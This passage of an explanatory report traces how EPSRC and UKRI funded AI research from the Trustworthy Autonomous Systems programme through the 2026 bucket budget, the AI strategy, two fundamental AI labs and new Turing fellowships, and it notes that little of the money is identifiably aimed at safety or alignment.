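Trustworthy Autonomous Systems was the programme closest to EPSRC's own ideas. It followed the priority in the 2019 delivery plan, and the University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020) says that it originated through EPSRC. EPSRC ran the programme, but its funding of about £33 million had to come from a central fund, the Strategic Priorities Fund.

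Southampton led the hub, with Nottingham and King's, and the hub coordinated six research "nodes" elsewhere. Gopal Ramchurn was its lead researcher, and the University of Southampton also lists Wendy Hall on the team. The systems included driverless cars, drones and "smart" devices as well as robots. Researchers were to make them trustworthy in principle and trusted in practice, which are separate aims because people's trust in a machine doesn't always match how good it is.

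This was the largest of these investments to have safety as its main purpose. Controls, Drives & Automation's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems projects* describes the aim as systems designed and tested to work reliably and in a way that suits their legal, ethical and social setting. This is safety in the usual engineering sense, such as making sure a delivery drone doesn't fall on anyone. It has less to do with whether a very capable AI system might work against its owners.

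The consultancy Technopolis evaluated the Strategic Priorities Fund as a whole in *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) Final Evaluation* (2026). Rosemberg, Brown and Yordanova give a shorter account in *Final Evaluation of the UKRI Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF)* (2026). Trustworthy Autonomous Systems received only about 4% of the fund's money, so the fund's overall results are weak evidence of how the programme performed, just as the Challenge Fund's overall results are for the robotics hubs.

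### The Alan Turing Institute

EPSRC has funded the Alan Turing Institute since setting it up in 2015, with Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, Warwick and University College London as founding partners. The Institute originally focused on "big data" and algorithms, and AI became part of its national role only after the Hall-Pesenti review. By the time of the Sector Deal, its funding included £42 million from EPSRC and £30 million from Lloyd's Register, Intel and Arm, and eight more universities had joined. By then it was also using UKRI money to deliver the £39.3 million programme and the first fellowships. The Spring Budget of March 2024 announced another £100 million for the Institute over five years. In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, pressed it to concentrate on defence and national security, and warned that the government might review its longer-term funding in 2026.

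### Who was in charge?

Philip Nelson was still running EPSRC when UKRI took it over and when ministers launched the Sector Deal. On 3 May 2018, a week after that launch, the science minister Sam Gyimah named Lynn Gladden as Nelson's successor. Gladden was a chemical engineer at Cambridge known for using magnetic resonance imaging to study industrial processes. According to the UK government's *Professor Lynn Gladden selected as Executive Chair*, she would start in October.

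Gladden was therefore not responsible for the decision to make AI a priority, or for the £100 million for doctoral centres, which the government had promised before it chose her. Her influence is easier to see in the 2019 plan, for which she wrote the foreword. It proposed a new board to advise on EPSRC's largest investments, along with up to three deputy chairs. Trustworthy Autonomous Systems also took shape while she was in post, though UKRI made the decision to fund it.

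UKRI later extended her term to September 2026, but she left in the summer of 2023. UKRI's *Interim EPSRC Executive Chair appointed* says she was stepping down after five years and gives no reason. Ottoline Leyser, UKRI's chief executive, praised her part in establishing UKRI and in its programmes for new technologies.

Miles Padgett, a Glasgow physicist who works on optics and already sat on EPSRC's council, became interim executive chair on 3 July 2023. The University of Glasgow's *Prof Miles Padgett appointed as interim executive chair of EPSRC* (2023) announced the appointment only three days beforehand. The second round of doctoral centres and two Turing fellowships came through that October, but UKRI had drawn up the shortlist for the centres before he arrived. He was in charge for about six months. In November the government named Charlotte Deane, an Oxford professor and chief AI officer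 of the company Exscientia, as the next executive chair, and IPESearch's *EPSRC names new executive chair* (2023) gave January 2024 as her expected start date.

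## How did AI become UKRI's largest sector priority?

In 2023 UKRI began Responsible AI UK, a national research programme that Gopal Ramchurn leads from Southampton. Ramchurn also led the hub for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, and the new programme extended much the same concerns from autonomous machines to AI in general. In February 2024, EPSRC put £80 million into nine AI research hubs.

UKRI's *£100m boost in AI research will propel transformative innovations* presents the hubs as part of a larger package. The Arts and Humanities Research Council supplied another £9.6 million for work on responsible AI. The International Science Partnerships Fund provided a further £9 million for research partnerships with the United States, which EPSRC delivered. EPSRC's own money made up about four-fifths of the £98.6 million total.

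Three hubs work on the mathematics and computation behind AI, and six on its use in science, engineering and real-world data. Oxford's hub uses geometry, topology and probability to improve AI methods, while Lancaster's tries to build measures of uncertainty into them. Liverpool and Imperial share a chemistry hub in which AI directs robots that run experiments. Edinburgh has two hubs, one on cause and effect in health data and one on designing electronics. Average funding is just under £9 million a hub. No hub has AI safety as its main subject, although several list security or trustworthiness among their aims.

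### Charlotte Deane

Charlotte Deane had led EPSRC for about a month when it announced the hubs, so her predecessors must have overseen most of the selection. Unlike them, she came from a job in AI, as chief AI officer of Exscientia, which designs drugs with AI. Her field at Oxford was structural bioinformatics, which uses computers to study the shapes of biological molecules.

She had also been EPSRC's deputy executive chair and had run UKRI's response to COVID-19, according to UKRI's *New Executive Chair of EPSRC named*. The Commons science committee looked at her details and decided it did not need to question her before she started.

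By February 2026 Deane was also senior responsible owner (SRO) of UKRI's AI programme. As SRO, she answers for AI spending across UKRI, including money that EPSRC never had. The role exists because UKRI changed how it divides its budget.

### The bucket budget

In the 2025 spending review, the government promised £86 billion for public research and development over the four years from April 2026. UKRI's share was £38.6 billion. In earlier years, UKRI announced how much each council would get. In December 2025, *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* instead divided the money by purpose, into what ministers and officials call buckets.

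Salmon and Coe give the four-year totals in *The great UKRI budget shake-up*. Bucket one, for curiosity-driven research, has £14.5 billion. Bucket two, for the priorities of government and society, has £8.3 billion, and bucket three, for helping innovative companies grow, has £7.4 billion. The remaining £8.4 billion pays for support for all three, such as PhD training and infrastructure.

Buckets two and three are mostly organised around the sectors in the government's industrial strategy, and AI has its own line in each. UKRI gave figures for individual councils only for applicant-led research, in bucket one.

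| Budget line | 2026–27 | 2029–30 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted AI research (bucket two) | £143m | £397m | +178% |
| Support for AI companies (bucket three) | £101m | £127m | +26% |
| AI, both buckets | £244m | £524m | +115% |
| EPSRC applicant-led research, all subjects | £292m | £295m | +1% |
| Applicant-led research, all councils | £815m | £866m | +6% |

The AI budget line totals about £1.58 billion over the four years, or roughly 4% of UKRI's budget. No other named industrial sector gets as much. Ministers and UKRI have both described the figure as "over" £1.6 billion, which slightly overstates it.

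Nearly all the growth in AI funding is in research rather than support for companies. Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (2025) reports that bucket two as a whole will grow by £252 million between 2026–27 and 2029–30, from £1,924 million to £2,176 million a year. AI research alone will grow by £254 million, so the rest of the bucket will get £2 million less a year by the end of the period, before inflation. Because quantum technologies will gain £34 million over the same period, other areas must lose funding.

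Some of AI's growth may be due to the timing of UKRI's move to a new funding system. Councils are still paying for AI grants they awarded under the old system, and UKRI does not expect to finish the move until April 2027. If some of those older grants are not counted in the AI budget line, UKRI is spending more on AI research in 2026–27 than the £143 million listed, and the true rise is less steep than the figures suggest.

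The priority came from ministers. In her foreword to the AI strategy that UKRI published two months after the budget, Deane wrote that the government had already set a national agenda through its AI Opportunities Action Plan, its industrial strategy and a plan for AI in science. UKRI then had to decide how much to spend on that agenda. Ian Chapman, who became UKRI's chief executive in 2025, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that the allocation exercise took about 12 weeks. He expected the figures for 2030 to turn out "precisely wrong", and said UKRI could move money between sectors and buckets as it learned more, so the planned £397 million could still change.

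### Whose money is it?

The £1.58 billion belongs to UKRI. Under the old system, almost every council ran its own AI programmes, and Innovate UK and Research England also funded AI. In *Ian Chapman maps the changes to UKRI's budget between 2026 and 2030*, Chapman said that finding UKRI's total spending on AI would have meant adding up around a dozen sources of money. He told MPs that the councils' efforts had sometimes overlapped or conflicted.

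UKRI has now pooled much of that money in one programme. A board oversees it, with members from government departments with an interest in AI, and staff from several councils work on it together. Deane is accountable for the results, which was Chapman's main reason for the change. But medical researchers, social scientists and companies can all receive its funding, and much of the support for companies goes through Innovate UK.

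EPSRC's separate applicant-led budget funds ideas that researchers put forward themselves, in any subject in the council's field. The AI grants it pays for do not count towards the AI line. In 2026–27 this budget is twice the size of the one for targeted AI research, but by 2029–30 the targeted AI budget will be about a third larger than the applicant-led one.

### Can anyone compare it with what came before?

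UKRI said in its budget document that it was "not possible to directly compare these allocations to previous budgets". The old accounts listed money by council and discipline, and nobody had labelled past grants by purpose. Salmon and Coe at first suspected that UKRI's claim might be a way to hide cuts, but concluded that it was basically true.

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee, was less satisfied. When she pressed Chapman in February 2026, he conceded that a comparison was "possible, of course", but would take a great deal of retrospective bookkeeping. Onwurah said that MPs could not hold UKRI to account for a change they could not measure. Chapman roughly estimated that UKRI had previously spent about half its money on curiosity-driven research and a quarter each on applied research and companies, much the same split as it now planned.

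A month later UKRI published a diagram that traces its old funding streams into the new buckets. Rathbone (2026), in *'High-level mapping' and past comparisons*, welcomed it on behalf of the Campaign for Science and Engineering, which lobbies for research funding. The diagram helps show the broad split between buckets, but it is too coarse to show how much more AI is getting than it did in 2025.

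Rathbone also questioned what UKRI counts as curiosity-driven. Most of bucket one is quality-related funding, the block grants that Research England gives universities based on the quality of their past research. Universities can spend these grants as they like, so some of the money pays for applied work. Applicant-led grants total £3.3 billion over the four years, less than a quarter of the bucket.

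### Is flat cash a cut?

The Royal Society of Biology made the most direct complaint about applicant-led money. In a letter to UKRI, it pointed out that the biology council's applicant-led budget would rise only from £112 million to £117 million by 2029–30. Prices would rise faster, and the average grant was already getting more expensive, so the council would fund fewer grants.

The same argument applies more strongly to EPSRC, because its budget rises by 1% while the biology council's rises by over 4%. If inflation runs at 2% a year, EPSRC's £295 million in 2029–30 would be worth £278 million in 2026–27 prices, a real-terms cut of almost 5%.

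Chapman answered that UKRI was protecting this money. He told MPs that no council's applicant-led budget was declining. In *UKRI CEO updates the research community on areas of uncertainty*, he said the combined budgets would rise from £737 million in 2025–26 to £815 million the next year and £866 million by 2029–30. He also promised that UKRI would keep supporting the same breadth of ideas.

These figures are a good answer for the councils as a group but a poor one for EPSRC. The combined budget rises by 11% in the first year and then by about 2% a year, roughly enough to keep up with modest inflation. EPSRC gets only £3 million of the £51 million increase after 2026–27. It may have done well out of the first-year rise, in which case its small later increase would start from a higher base, but Chapman did not break that rise down by council. He also did not address inflation directly.

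In *Open letter from Ian Chapman to research and innovation community*, Chapman accepted that UKRI's choices would have "negative outcomes for some", but argued that without them UKRI would support nothing well enough to succeed. In September 2026, he again acknowledged in *One year of leading UKRI* that some researchers were suffering from the changes, and listed AI among the major investments under way.

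### What the AI strategy chose

UKRI launched its first AI strategy in February 2026, during an international AI summit in India, and promised "bold choices". It named five kinds of AI in which Britain might lead:

- explainable AI, whose decisions people can understand
- edge computing, which runs AI on or near the device that collects the data instead of in a distant data centre
- human-in-the-loop systems, which keep a person involved in decisions
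- agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence
- sustainable AI, which uses less energy and other resources

This list is broad, and the strategy's six areas for action are broader still, running from basic mathematics and skills to computing infrastructure and commercial adoption. The clearest choice is to avoid competing with the largest technology companies to build large language models. A public funder with a few hundred million pounds a year could not expect to win that competition. Chapman told MPs that UKRI would back narrow models, models for edge devices and other early-stage ideas that might one day take market share from today's large language models. These alternatives may not catch on, but universities are a sensible place to try them.

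Three specific sums were also mentioned at the launch: up to £250 million for computing capacity, up to £137 million for AI in science and £36 million for a supercomputer at Cambridge. The government or UKRI had already announced all three. The strategy's goals for 2031 include no figures, and it will be hard to check whether Britain has met one of them, which is to be "a global leader" in the chosen fields.

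### Safety and alignment

Deane writes in the foreword that UKRI has a duty to see that AI is "deployed safely and effectively", which will mean taking account of alignment, malicious use, environmental impact and regulation. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. The word does not appear in that sense in the rest of the strategy.

Safety gets more attention, under the heading of responsible and trustworthy AI. UKRI says it will support technical research on assurance, safety, explainability and reducing bias, and will connect researchers with regulators. By 2031 it wants regulated sectors to be using AI systems that have been shown to be safe and fair. It may also require the AI projects it funds to use particular tools or training for responsible development.

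The strategy uses "safety" in the same engineering sense as Trustworthy Autonomous Systems. Research on safety in this sense can also be useful for more capable systems. But the strategy does not discuss how people would keep control of AI that is better than they are at most tasks, and it sets no research goals for alignment.

The budget tables have a line for AI but none for safety research within it, and the strategy gives no figure for safety research either. Some individual programmes have published sums, such as the £9 million for partnerships with the United States, but that money was for AI for science as well as "safer, responsible, and trustworthy AI". An outsider therefore cannot say what share of the £1.58 billion will go to making AI safe, and could not easily tell if that share went up or down.

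### Two labs

UKRI announced the first large awards under the strategy on 23 June 2026. Two university laboratories for fundamental AI research will share up to £60 million.

David Barber of University College London, who also leads the hub on generative models, runs the Science of Fundamental AI Research (SOFAIR) Lab. Most current systems rely on a few similar designs and need enormous amounts of data and computing power. SOFAIR will look for new designs, drawing on computer science, statistics and neuroscience, and release open-source models that run on widely available hardware. Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh are partners.

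Jakob Foerster at Oxford leads the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery (BOLD) Lab, which also involves University College London and Imperial. BOLD is more concerned with how AI learns, and will work on new learning algorithms, AI that cooperates with people, and robots. Foerster said that Britain could not win simply by outspending the largest companies, and that the aim was AI that is more efficient, more open and "better aligned with human needs". That phrase is the closest either lab's announcement comes to alignment, but it does not describe a safety programme.

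UKRI originally planned to fund one lab with £40 million. It later doubled the number of labs to two and raised the total by half, to up to £60 million, and presented the change as going further than planned. If the labs share the money equally, each can get at most £30 million, a quarter less than the single lab would have had. Each lab must set aside £2 million for at least ten doctoral students.

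Each lab gets around £8 million at first, and the other £44 million or so depends on an assessment in autumn 2026. UKRI does not appear to have announced the result by early December. According to the University of Oxford, BOLD has held a launch event for more than 350 people and is recruiting partners and fellows, but its first £8 million could cover both, so they don't show that the rest has been released.

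It is still hard to separate EPSRC's AI funding from UKRI's. UKRI says the £60 million for the labs comes from EPSRC, but it also calls the labs the first major investment under the UKRI-wide strategy. It is unclear whether the £60 million counts towards the £1.58 billion.

### Twenty fellows

On 16 November 2026 UKRI named 20 new Turing AI Fellows, supported by more than £39 million of government money. EPSRC delivers the fellowships as part of UKRI's AI programme.

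The scheme has moved some way from its original purpose of keeping AI specialists in British universities. Only three of the new fellows hold Global Fellowships, which are meant to attract leading AI researchers from abroad. The remaining 17 are experts in other subjects who will use AI in their own work. Neil Cummins, an economic historian at the London School of Economics, will use it to read more than a million handwritten wills. Jonathan Phillips at Exeter will study how to design proteins.

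UKRI's announcement mentions safety mainly in connection with nuclear power, because Thiago Sogo Bezerra at King's College London hopes to improve the monitoring of reactors. Jocelyn Monroe's project at Oxford is nearer to AI safety, as it will use the search for dark matter to develop more trustworthy AI for spotting extremely rare events. A system that can do this reliably might be useful well beyond physics. On the whole, though, the awards are for spreading AI through the sciences and humanities.

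### Did a new prime minister change the plan?

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer in the summer of 2026, and his government soon closed the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had overseen UKRI. A former ministerial adviser saw the closure as a sign that Burnham wanted a "fresh start" on science funding, according to Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to 'fundamental policy redesign'* (2026). UKRI now answers to a larger Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

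So far the allocations have survived. Salmon (2026) reported in *Chris McDonald sets out the government's innovation priorities* that McDonald, the new science minister, had promised to build on the work of Patrick Vallance, who introduced the buckets. In October a senior official in the new department, Alexandra Jones, told MPs that the reorganisation had not changed the research budget or the way UKRI's funding was allocated.

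Two later decisions could still affect AI. Burnham has promised £1 billion through UKRI for "world-leading clusters", places with a concentration of strong research and companies. Salmon (2026), in *Where will the £1bn for world-leading clusters come from?*, reports that this is not new money but will come from changing priorities within UKRI, and that McDonald ruled out taking it from bucket one. Jones implied that UKRI would redirect existing commitments in buckets two and three, which contain the whole AI budget line. AI might lose little, since a cluster can specialise in it, but UKRI may have to choose projects partly by location.

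The second decision, in the October Budget, cut a further 1% from departments' capital budgets, which include research, for the three years from 2027–28. This came on top of an earlier 1% cut to help pay for defence. Coe (2026) estimates in *The Budget* that the department will have around £1 billion less over the period. If UKRI passed the cuts on evenly, the AI budget would lose about £29 million of its £1.58 billion. The department is still working out where the cuts will fall, and the details may have to wait for the 2027 spending review.
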